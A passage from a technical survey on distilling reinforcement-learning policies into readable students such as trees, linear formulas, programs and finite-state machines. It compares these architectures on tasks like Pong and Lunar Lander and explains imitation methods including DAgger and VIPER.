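It also reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels, and the next game ended at +18. But many revisions make the program worse. Over six Atari games, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far in the same run, so the method has to save its best program.

Language models are better at choosing the structure of a program than its exact numbers, so Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) replace every number in the program with a parameter and tune the parameters separately (*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*). The optimiser makes random changes and keeps those that help. This is quick because there are usually fewer than 20 parameters. Tuning raised the reward from 533 to 591 on a pendulum task and from 34 to 153 on a simulated four-legged robot.

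For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues have the model write only a list of quantities, such as the body's posture or the difference between two legs. An optimiser then fits a table of weights that turns these quantities into motor commands. The quantities are easy to understand, but the policy as a whole is linear with many weights and has the same problems as other linear policies.

A readable program can also perform well on one measure and badly on another. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a 59-line program for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The program has separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes. For example, above an altitude of 0.6 it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0. It succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for a network trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, but its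 average reward was lower (144 compared with 214). The search scored each program on ten episodes, and if the final comparison also used ten, the difference in success was a single landing. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu et al. (2026) report programs that performed about as well as PPO on two control tasks.

The policy may also depend on code outside the main program. In Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients*, a coding agent maintains the rules along with tests, records of past experiments, a memory and the code that detects the state. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) notes that Weng's controllers are competitive with PPO. To understand one of these controllers, a person has to read the state detectors as well as the rules.

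None of these programs copies a teacher, so reading the Pong program shows one way to win the game but not how any particular network plays it.

Language models can also write a program to match an existing policy. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a coding agent watches a hidden policy play games and can design opponents that push the policy into informative situations. The agent then submits a program, which is scored by how much closer its actions are to the hidden policy's than a random policy's are. If the random policy's average distance is 0.8 and the program's is 0.2, the agent scores 75%. The hidden policies are themselves programs, so a matching program always exists, whereas a neural network may have no short program that matches it.

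Several programs may also fit the same behaviour. The method in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) weights candidate programs by how well they predict an agent's actions. In one example, while a robot is carrying a toy, programs that send it to the dining room gain weight at first. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, the method gives more weight to a program for bringing toys to chairs. Showing the reader all the programs that still fit would be more honest than showing only the best one, particularly if they use different inputs.

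### Neural networks built to be read

Some neural networks have a structure that makes part of their computation readable. Most examples below learned their tasks directly, but the same designs could serve as students.

Many ordinary networks are already made of linear pieces. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is one linear formula. But there can be too many pieces to make sense of. A network with two inputs and one layer of 64 ReLUs can divide the input space into as many as 2,081 regions, each with its own formula.

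*Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) introduces the HyperCombinator, a network that limits this number. It has a small set of linear sub-policies, and another part of the network chooses which one to use in each state. The reader can see the exact weights behind any action and when the agent switches sub-policies. A few pieces can be enough on easy tasks, as with ORCAID's two rules for the mountain car. But ORCAID states the conditions for each rule, whereas the HyperCombinator uses a neural network to make the choice, so the reader can't see why it chose a particular sub-policy.

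Attention can reduce the number of inputs instead. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, trained a driving agent that divides the screen into 529 overlapping patches, scores them and passes only the positions of the top ten to its controller. The agent has fewer than 4,000 parameters and averaged 914 points on a racing task that counts as solved at 900. The ten patches show where the agent got its information and, unlike a saliency map, are part of how it chooses its actions.

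This guarantee is incomplete because the scoring step uses the whole image. A tree at the side of the road can affect the steering by changing which ten patches are selected, even if its own patch is not among them. The controller is also a small recurrent network, so the selected patches don't show how it uses their positions.

Sparse and modular networks limit the connections between units. A penalty during training can push most weights towards zero, and if a unit ends up with only two or three inputs, a person can plot what it does. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, also encouraged connections between nearby units, so that modules, or groups of units with a common function, formed. They found the modules with an algorithm that detects tightly connected clusters. In small grid worlds, separate modules for movement along different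 axes appeared consistently. They confirmed each module's function by changing its weights and checking how the agent's movement changed.

Modules divide a large problem into smaller ones. Two fully connected layers of 20 units have 400 weights between them, while two separate modules with 10 units per layer have 200 in total. But each module is still a neural network, so a reader can know that one controls horizontal movement without knowing the rule it uses.

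### Policies with memory

A student that sees only the current observation will fail if the teacher relies on memory. Suppose a robot sees an arrow pointing left or right, walks down a corridor for three steps and then has to turn the way the arrow pointed. The junction looks the same in both cases. If both arrows are equally common, a student without memory can copy the first four steps but has to guess the fifth. It agrees with the teacher in 90% of steps but takes the wrong turn half the time.

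One can test whether a teacher uses its memory by giving it the same observation after different histories and checking whether its action changes. If the action changes, the student needs some record of the past. The simplest record is a fixed window of recent observations. Five are enough in this example, but a longer corridor would need a longer window. A PID program keeps a running total of past errors, which works only if that total is what the teacher's memory stores.

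A more general solution is a finite-state machine. It has a limited number of memory states, an action for each one, and a table that gives the next state after each observation. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Greydanus and Fern, 2019) extracts such a machine from a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of continuous numbers.

1. **Record the network.** The teacher acts, and the method saves its memory and its processed observation at every step.
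2. **Learn short codes.** One small network compresses the memory into a code in which every number is −1, 0 or 1, and learns to reconstruct the original from it. Another does the same for the observations.
3. **Insert the codes.** The method puts both small networks into the teacher, so that all information passes through the codes, and retrains the result to choose the same actions as before.
4. **Write the table.** The new network acts, and the method notes which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code.
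5. **Merge duplicates.** If two memory codes have the same action and lead to equivalent states after every observation, they become one state.

Suppose that after a left arrow, the robot's memory at successive steps in the corridor is (0.93, −0.88), (0.84, −0.79) and (0.71, −0.42). Rounding turns these into the codes (1, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). With either of the two distinct codes, the robot goes forward in the corridor and turns left at the junction, so the codes merge into one state. The arrow puts the finished machine into one of the first two states below.

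| Memory state | Action | Next state in the corridor | Next state at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw left arrow | Go forward | Saw left arrow | Turning left |
| Saw right arrow | Go forward | Saw right arrow | Turning right |
| Turning left | Turn left | End | End |
| Turning right | Turn right | End | End |

The table shows that the robot remembers only the arrow's direction, which would be hard to tell from the network's numbers.

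Koul and colleagues extracted machines from agents for six Atari games. For Pong, a machine with three memory states and ten observation codes played perfectly. Its next state depended only on the latest observation, so the agent was not using its memory. For Bowling and Freeway, each machine had a single observation code, so the agents ignored the screen and followed a fixed sequence of actions.

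The codes have no names, so a person has to work out what each one stands for. The retraining in step 3 can also change the policy, so anyone using the machine to explain the original network should measure how well the two agree.

The table also grows quickly as the agent has to remember more. Ten independent yes-or-no facts can require 1,024 memory states. The Sokoban agent that holds planned routes for four boxes would probably need a table far too large for anyone to read.

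A coarser machine may still be useful for such agents. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) build finite-state models of agents based on language models. They simplify the agent's logs into a smaller set of events, then infer a machine that fits the sequences. They applied this to an agent that tested the security of 12 vulnerable computers. The machine describes the agent's strategy in the recorded runs, but it can miss anything the simplified events leave out.

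## Comparing student architectures on the same tasks

Most of the studies so far test one or two kinds of student, each on its own tasks and teachers, so their scores don't show which kind is best. It is fairer to train several kinds of student on the same teachers and measure them all the same way. Kohler and colleagues ran the largest such comparison, training about 40,000 students.

### Time and size

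Their 15 settings cover linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. The tasks are classic control problems such as the mountain car, simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, and Atari games in which the student's input is a list of objects. The comparison of architectures doesn't depend on a single training method, because Kohler and colleagues used three: behaviour cloning, which uses only states the teacher visits; DAgger; and Q-DAgger, a version of DAgger that uses the teacher's Q-values to weight states more heavily where a mistake does more harm.

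Kohler and colleagues write every student out as plain sequential code because running time and program size, their two proxies for simulatability, allow a fair comparison only if every policy is in the same form. A neural network usually does its arithmetic through a library, which fits many multiplications into one line and runs them in fast compiled code, whereas a tree made of if-else statements has neither advantage.

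Two students can rank differently by running time than by program size. For example, a balanced tree with 64 leaves is faster but longer than a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of four units and three actions. The tree's program contains 63 tests but runs only six of them to choose an action. The network's program contains 47 weights and constants and uses all of them every time, in 36 multiplications and about as many additions.

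Trees did best when measured by time, but small networks could do better when measured by size. This supports Lipton's point that a compact network may be more transparent than a large tree, at least for someone who wants to read the whole policy.

### No best student for every task

A small network gave the best trade-off between return and readability on Lunar Lander, while a tree did on Pong. A likely reason is that landing requires considering speed, height and angle together, whereas Pong mostly requires comparing the heights of the ball and the paddle. None of the students solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 172 object features.

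The number of inputs in the state predicted readability better than the other task properties that Kohler and colleagues examined, partly because a linear policy needs more numbers when there are more inputs. It needs 9 for the mountain car but 36 for Lunar Lander, which has eight inputs and four actions. Removing inputs that the policy doesn't need may therefore help a reader more than switching architectures.

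Small networks are also easier to verify. Verifying a policy means proving that it has some property in every state of a region. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a mountain car always pushes left when it is rolling quickly to the left near the bottom of the valley. Kohler and colleagues found that verification took longer for larger networks. In the worst case, a verifier has to check every combination of units being on or off, which means 256 combinations for 8 ReLUs and more than 4 billion for 32.

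A policy that a computer can verify may still be far too long for a person to read. The decision trees built for verification in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20.

### Trees and regressions on the same teachers

Qian and colleagues compared fewer kinds of student but measured both agreement and return. They trained teachers with three standard algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) and recorded 1,000 episodes from each. They then fitted three students to the recorded actions: a decision tree, logistic regression (here, a linear policy with softmax probabilities), and linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it. The table gives each student's return as a percentage of its teacher's.

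| Task and teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

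Trees did best on Ms. Pac-Man, but neither trees nor logistic regression won consistently on the other two games. The percentages for Lunar Lander can mislead because its scores can be negative. A student that scores −200 has −100% of the return of a teacher that scores 200, but −1,000% if the teacher scores 20. Qian and colleagues describe the A2C and DQN agents for Lunar Lander as weaker, so the extreme figures in the last two rows partly reflect poor teachers.

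With the DQN lander, the tree chose the teacher's action in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much return. Agreement counts a harmless mistake high above the ground the same as one just before touchdown. Small deviations can add up until the student is following a different path, which is why Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that a lower error didn't always bring a higher return with ORCAID. A student can also earn a higher return by departing from a weak teacher.

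Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. On that basis, logistic regression would be the better replacement for the teacher. The tree would be the slightly better surrogate, though it still picks a different action from the teacher in more than a fifth of states.

A more complex student doesn't always match its teacher more closely. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid study, a random forest matched the network's preferred action in 63.3% of test states, while a much smaller single tree matched it in 78.3%.

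Qian and colleagues measured the performance of full trees but printed them cut to a depth of three, so their comparison doesn't show how well a tree of readable size would play. By contrast, the logistic regression they printed for Lunar Lander has the same 36 numbers as the one they tested.

The training data can matter as much as the architecture. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted the students for Ms. Pac-Man to only 36 states, one for each pair of the nine actions. With so few examples, a tree could score poorly because of the sample rather than its architecture.

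### Why action numbers mislead linear regression

Linear regression did badly because the action numbers are only labels. In Lunar Lander, 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right engine. Suppose the teacher switches directly from the left engine to the right one as the craft tilts. The student's output is a weighted sum, so it has to rise smoothly from 1 to 3. As it passes 2, the student fires the main engine where the teacher never would.

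If a linear regression student is trained to predict the action's number, renumbering the actions would produce a different student even though the teacher had not changed. The problem gets worse with more actions, and RoadRunner has 18. Linear regression can work on a task like CartPole, which has only two actions and therefore none numbered between them. It is also a reasonable choice when the action is a quantity, such as a force. Logistic regression avoids the problem by giving each action its own score.

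A few worked examples won't reveal the fault. Qian and colleagues show a Lunar Lander state in which the formula gives 2.02, which rounds to 2, the action for the main engine. But they warn that the return still collapsed over an episode despite such successes on single states.

### Teachers that always take the same action

The table leaves out two of Qian and colleagues' teachers because they don't test the students. The A2C agent for Ms. Pac-Man took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the one for RoadRunner took action 4 in all 278,159. A tree with a single leaf copies either of them perfectly, and logistic regression can't be fitted to them because it needs at least two different actions.

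If a teacher takes one action in 94% of states, a student with 95% agreement has learned almost nothing about when the teacher does something else. Reporting the share of the most common action alongside the agreement score makes such cases easier to spot. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* excludes any network whose most common action makes up at least 90% of its choices on random inputs.

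### An earlier comparison of trees and kernel machines

The conflict between size and time also appears in an older study, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020), which distilled a mountain-car network with 1,419 parameters into ordinary and soft trees of depths 2 to 9. The best soft tree, of depth 5, came close to the network's return with 190 parameters. An ordinary tree of depth 8 did about as well as the network with 446 parameters. The soft tree is smaller, but it computes 31 weighted sums for every action, whereas the ordinary tree makes at most eight comparisons.

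The ordinary trees agreed more with the network at each added level of depth, but the soft trees' agreement peaked at depth 5. On CartPole, an ordinary tree with only three tests reached the maximum score, while its teacher had 38,531 parameters. CartPole is therefore too easy to show much difference between architectures.

Dahlin and colleagues also asked whether student and teacher do equally well from the same starting states. They ran both from m states and computed

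$$\text{NRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\big(V_T(s)-V_S(s)\big)^2}}{\max_s |V_S(s)|}$$

where V_T(s) and V_S(s) are the returns that the teacher and the student earned from state s. On the mountain car, this error barely changed with depth, and action agreement was a better guide to the student's return. A low error would not show that the student acts like the teacher, because two cars can reach the flag in the same number of steps with different pushes.

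The hardest task was driving a racing car from an image of 96 by 96 pixels. The soft trees failed. Ordinary trees matched the network from a depth of 16 on single tracks and at a depth of 20 on a set of three. Kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current frame with stored training frames, also matched it. Both may have largely memorised the laps. The car always started from the same point on a familiar track, and the validation frames were a random sample from the same laps as the training frames. The most compact kernel machine for all three tracks still stored about a thousand frames, too many for a person to compare.

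### How many linear formulas a task needs

Another way to compare tasks is to keep one kind of student and let it grow until it copies the teacher reasonably well. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) does this with linear formulas. Each formula belongs to a reference point, and the student uses the formula whose point is nearest to the current state. Training starts with one point and adds more in states where the student's actions score poorly under the teacher's own value estimates.

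| Task | Inputs | Formulas | Numbers in the student | Student's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 | 6 | 30 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 56 | about 1,460 | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 117 | about 14,500 | 226.0 | 313.0 |

These are averages over 20 runs on versions of the tasks with continuous actions. The count of numbers includes the weights, the constants and the coordinates of the reference points. This count grows much faster than the number of formulas because every formula gets longer as the state gets larger, in line with Kohler and colleagues' finding about inputs. On Lunar Lander, placing the points at random used about three times as many formulas and achieved a slightly higher return.

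The smallest student they print for the mountain car has three formulas. Near the bottom of the valley, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567. At x = −0.5, this is negative for a car at rest, so the student first pushes left, and it pushes right only once the car is rolling right faster than about 0.016. High on the right-hand slope, the force is always 1, full power towards the flag. Kohler and colleagues' linear policy, by contrast, pushes a resting car right and can brake on the final climb. Even on this small task, a readable policy describes how one agent drives, and other agents can sensibly drive differently.

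With 56 reference points in eight dimensions, it is hard for a person to see where one formula stops applying and another starts. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a better description of the boundaries to future work.

### Whether time and size reflect human effort

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a measure close to Kohler and colleagues' running time. They counted the operations a model performs on an input and asked 1,000 people to do the same calculation by hand. Each person worked through a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, then gave the new answer after a small change to the input. The answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

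| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People took longer as the number of operations rose, whichever model they used, but their accuracy clearly dropped only with trees. Some people needed more than 30 minutes for one network, even though the networks had only one hidden layer of three units and at most five inputs. Running time is therefore a reasonable guide to how long a person will need to trace a decision, but a weaker guide to whether they will get it right.

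The study can't fully separate the effect of the kind of model from the effect of the amount of work. The networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, and people saw the trees as diagrams but the other two models as forms to fill in. But *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar result. Its participants used a tree or a decision list faster than a small network and rated both more highly. Qian and colleagues also tested readers, but only with a tree, so their results can't be used to rank the architectures.

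There is less evidence for program size. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that longer sets of rules slowed people down but had much less effect on accuracy. New concepts also slowed them down, even when they were named. A byte count does not measure this, since defining "ball above paddle" once can shorten a program but gives the reader another idea to remember. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) accordingly treats length, the number of concepts and repeated conditions as separate kinds of complexity.

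Measures of time and size also don't account for what the inputs mean. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, but they concede that people may find a larger tree easier to read if its inputs are clear.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also calls being able to work out a model's answer "a minimal requirement". Time and size are useful for discarding students that nobody could follow and for comparing students that take the same inputs. They can't show that a reader has understood the student, and they give no information about the teacher.

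### Choosing an architecture

The form of the rule a policy follows can matter more than how student architectures rank in general. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* includes a simulated grazing agent whose network mostly moves it towards the most grass. A formula that picks the largest of four numbers (the grass in three directions and the agent's age) matched about 99% of its actions. A tree has to build these comparisons from separate thresholds, and readers have to trace even a five-test tree path by path.

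The table below gives starting points. Most rows are based on one or two tasks, so it is worth training a second kind of student. If two students match the teacher about equally well but rely on different inputs, as the boosted trees and additive curves did for the four-legged robot, at least one is a misleading explanation of the teacher.

| Task | To replace the teacher | To explain the teacher |
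|---|---|---|
| Few inputs and actions, as in Mountain Car | A linear policy or a small tree | Both, to see whether they use the inputs in the same way |
| Named objects and separate actions, as in Pong | A tree that can test differences between positions | The same tree, checked in states where correlated objects move apart |
| Several physical measurements and separate actions, as in Lunar Lander | Logistic regression, then a small network | Whichever agrees most at a size people can read |
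| Continuous forces | Linear formulas for a few regions | Linear formulas or additive curves, whichever is closer to the teacher's forces |
| The action depends on which input is largest | A short formula | A short formula |
| The right action depends on the past | A program that stores values, or a finite-state machine | A finite-state machine |
| Someone has to prove a safety property | A tree, even a large one, or a very small network | No student, because a proof about the student doesn't cover the teacher |
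| Only pixels are available | Any of the above, once there are named objects or concepts | The same, after a test for omitted information |
| The teacher almost always takes one action | That action, if the return is good enough | A student trained and tested mainly on the exceptions |

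## Training the student by imitation

After choosing a student's inputs and architecture, researchers still have to decide which states it learns from, how to label them and which mistakes count most. Two trees of the same size can differ a lot because of these decisions, even if they have the same teacher. Most methods use some or all of these steps:

1. **Fix the teacher.** Stop its learning, and decide whether it always takes its most probable action or picks at random according to its probabilities.
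2. **Gather states.** Let the teacher act for some episodes and record the states it visits.
3. **Label them.** Record the teacher's action in each state, or its probability for every action.
4. **Weight them.** Give more weight to states where a mistake would cost more. Some methods skip this step.
5. **Fit the student.** Use ordinary supervised learning, such as CART for a tree.
6. **Let the student act.** Record the states it reaches, and ask the teacher what it would do in each one.
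7. **Repeat.** Add the new states to the old ones and refit the student.
8. **Select by return.** Run the students from all the rounds on new episodes and keep the best, which is often not the last.

Behaviour cloning stops after step 5.

### Why cloned students drift

Suppose a teacher balances a pole so well that it never leans more than 2 degrees. A tree cloned from this teacher makes a small mistake and the pole leans 4 degrees. The training data contain no such state, so the tree's action there depends on thresholds that CART chose for other states. The tree is likely to make another mistake, which takes the pole even further from the states in the data.

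Small error rates can therefore grow quickly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If the model is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, it should make about one mistake in 100 steps. By their formula, it makes about 29 when it predicts from its own previous outputs instead.

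They also give a general bound. If the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, and each step costs at most 1, the student's extra cost over T steps is at most

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the student can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can spoil. With continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with episode length, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

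### How DAgger corrects the drift

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, adds steps 6 and 7. When the cloned tree lets the pole lean 4 degrees, the teacher labels that state with the push it would make, so the next tree can learn to recover. In early rounds the teacher can also take some of the actions, because a poor student reaches states that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that letting the student take every action from the second round on often works best.

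The bound for a student that disagrees with its teacher in a share ε of the states it reaches itself is

$$u\,T\varepsilon$$

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. In the earlier mountain-car example, one wrong push cost 4 steps. If no wrong push ever cost more, a student with 1% disagreement would need at most 4 × 200 × 0.01 = 8 extra steps on average. The behaviour-cloning bound for 1% disagreement is 200² × 0.01 = 400 steps, twice the length of the longest episode. But if one wrong push can drop a pole and forfeit all later reward, u is about as large as T and DAgger's bound is no better.

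DAgger's guarantee also requires the student's fitting method to be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single student in hindsight. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists gradient descent among the methods that can meet this condition. Growing a decision tree greedily does not meet it.

### Students too simple to copy their teachers

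*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, −log of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. The paper also shows that, for deterministic teachers, DAgger and similar methods can't improve on this without further assumptions. In its experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the students fell no further behind their teachers on longer episodes.

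However, their proof assumes that some student of the chosen kind can copy the teacher exactly, which a ten-leaf tree almost never can. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this assumption, a cloned student's error can grow with the length of the episode, even when a much better student of the same kind exists. DAgger does not fully solve the problem either, because the result covers any method that adds up a separate loss for each step.

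A student that can't avoid all mistakes should make the ones that harm its performance least. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that the student must act in the environment to find out which mistakes those are. They add that copying a good action may be useless if the student can't perform the actions that should follow. For example, a robot may learn to bring a peg close to a hole as its teacher does, but lack the dexterity to insert it.

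Labelling effort matters less here than in most work on imitation, because a neural-network teacher can label a million states with little computation. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) finds that letting the student act is worthwhile when labelling effort is counted per state and the teacher can recover from mistakes with little loss. With a neural-network teacher, the main constraint is simulator time, or the risk of letting a half-trained student control real equipment.

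### VIPER and its weights

DAgger treats every disagreement alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, noticed that it ignores something the teacher often knows, which is how much each action is worth. Their method VIPER, a version of Q-DAgger for decision trees, gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the value that the worst possible action would lose if the teacher took over afterwards. VIPER then works as follows:

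1. The teacher plays M episodes, and VIPER stores the states and the teacher's actions.
2. VIPER draws a new training set from everything stored so far, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. CART grows a tree on this set.
4. The tree plays M episodes, and the teacher labels the states it reaches.
5. After N rounds of steps 2 to 4, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

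For the game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. CART needs no changes because states are drawn in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the two actions in one state have values of 10 and 9.9, and the two actions in another have values of 10 and −50. The weights are the differences, 0.1 and 60. If the data contain 1,000 states of the first kind and 10 of the second, the total weights are 100 and 600, so the 10 high-stakes states supply about 86% of the new training set.

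Suppose the tree has room for only one test. Test A sorts all the low-stakes states correctly but only half of the high-stakes ones, and test B does the reverse.

| Test | Low-stakes errors | High-stakes errors | Agreement | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1,000 | 5 of 10 | 99.5% | 300 |
| B | 500 of 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 50.5% | 50 |

Unweighted CART picks test A and VIPER picks test B. VIPER's tree is a better replacement for the teacher, but as an explanation it is wrong about half of what the teacher does.

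Weighting can also make trees much smaller. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, whereas DAgger needed 7,967.

### What VIPER's guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues first prove an exact result. In each state the student reaches, take the teacher's V(s) and subtract its Q-value for the student's action. The sum of these losses over an episode is, on average, the difference in return between teacher and student. Their guarantee for Q-DAgger builds on this:

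$$R_T - R_S \le T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

R_T and R_S are the returns of the teacher and of the best student found, ε_N is the average weighted error of the best possible student in hindsight, and the last term is small by comparison. The bound no longer contains the factor u, but the weights in ε_N now account for the stakes. A student can therefore have a good bound on a dangerous task if it is accurate in the critical states.

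The guarantee doesn't strictly hold for VIPER's trees because it requires a convex loss, one with no suboptimal minima where the fitting can get stuck. A tree's loss jumps as a threshold passes a training state, so it isn't convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning method gives trees the property the proof requires, and they call their use of CART a heuristic.

The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows with T². For a 200-step task, T² is already 40,000, while the Pong experiment ran for 80 rounds. Even if the bound were valid, it would guarantee only that the student is close to the best of its kind. If no ten-leaf tree can play the game, ε_N is large and a bad tree can still satisfy the bound.

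The weight is a rough measure. If a state has three actions worth 10, 9.9 and −50, VIPER gives the state a weight of 60 and penalises both wrong actions equally, although the one worth 9.9 is nearly harmless.

If the teacher has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A state where the teacher's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 gets a weight of about 6.9, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 gets about 0.4. These weights measure the teacher's confidence. They reflect how much the choice of action matters only if the teacher's probabilities rise exponentially with the actions' values, as some training algorithms are designed to ensure.

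### Hard labels, sampled labels and probabilities

VIPER uses hard labels, which each name a single action. The version of DAgger in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) samples each label from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher pushes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, the sampled label is "left" 60% of the time. A student can also learn from the probabilities themselves, in which case its training target is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right.

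| Label | What the student receives | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | "Left" on every visit | Left is the top choice |
| Sampled | "Left" on about 60 of 100 visits | Roughly 0.6 and 0.4, after many visits |
| Full probabilities | 0.6 and 0.4 on every visit | Exactly 0.6 and 0.4, from one visit |

Sampled labels are noisy. Over 100 visits, the share of "left" will typically miss 60% by about 5 percentage points.

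They also need a suitable loss. If training counts mismatches, a student that always pushes left is wrong 40% of the time, while one that copies the teacher's probabilities is wrong 48% of the time, so the less accurate copy scores better. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. But it becomes infinite if the student gives zero probability to an action the teacher takes, as a leaf does when none of its training states had that action. Rohatgi and colleagues show that access to the teacher's probabilities makes it possible to smooth the loss and avoid this.

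Hard labels are usually enough for a replacement that will always take its top action. A surrogate should learn the teacher's action probabilities if the teacher samples its actions from them. Hard labels also don't show when two actions are nearly tied, like "run" and "run and jump" in the Mario game, so a small tree may waste tests telling them apart.

### Policy improvement as the criterion

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, give every action its own cost. They start from a formula that reinforcement learning algorithms use to judge whether a new policy improves on an old one:

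$$R_S = R_T + \sum_s \rho_S(s)\,A_T(s, a_S(s))$$

Here ρ_S(s) measures how often the student visits state s, with later visits discounted, a_S(s) is the student's action there, and A_T is that action's advantage under the teacher. Nobody knows which states the student will visit before it exists, so Li and colleagues use the teacher's states instead. Their tree minimises

$$\sum_{s \in D_T} \Big[-A_T(s, a_S(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\big(a_S(s) \neq a_T(s)\big)\Big]$$

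where D_T is the set of recorded states and the second term charges a fixed amount α for any disagreement. In the state with actions worth 10, 9.9 and −50, the wrong actions now cost 0.1 + α and 60 + α.

The raw cost is a poor criterion for choosing tests. If a split leaves both new groups with the same action as before, the total cost doesn't change, so CART scores a good test the same as a useless one. Li and colleagues therefore choose tests by the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly the costs are spread over the actions.

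The table gives average returns on CartPole, where the teacher scored 200. All the trees learned from fixed recordings of the teacher.

| Node limit | Behaviour cloning | Fitting Q-values | Advantage only | Advantage plus α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175.7 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 12.1 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 12.5 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 26.4 | 199.2 | 194.7 |

Small trees did badly when trained with the advantage alone. The method assumes that student and teacher visit similar states, but a small tree soon reaches states its teacher would not. The penalty for disagreeing with the teacher keeps the tree closer to the teacher's behaviour. Li and colleagues chose α from five values based on the returns, which somewhat favours the last column over behaviour cloning. Trees fitted to the teacher's Q-values failed at every size, as they did on the mountain car,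 even though Q-values contain more information than the actions. Rusu and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained networks on Q-values with squared error.

### Rewarding agreement

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that VIPER and similar methods pursue reward when they are supposed to explain the teacher. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return U when it evaluates a student:

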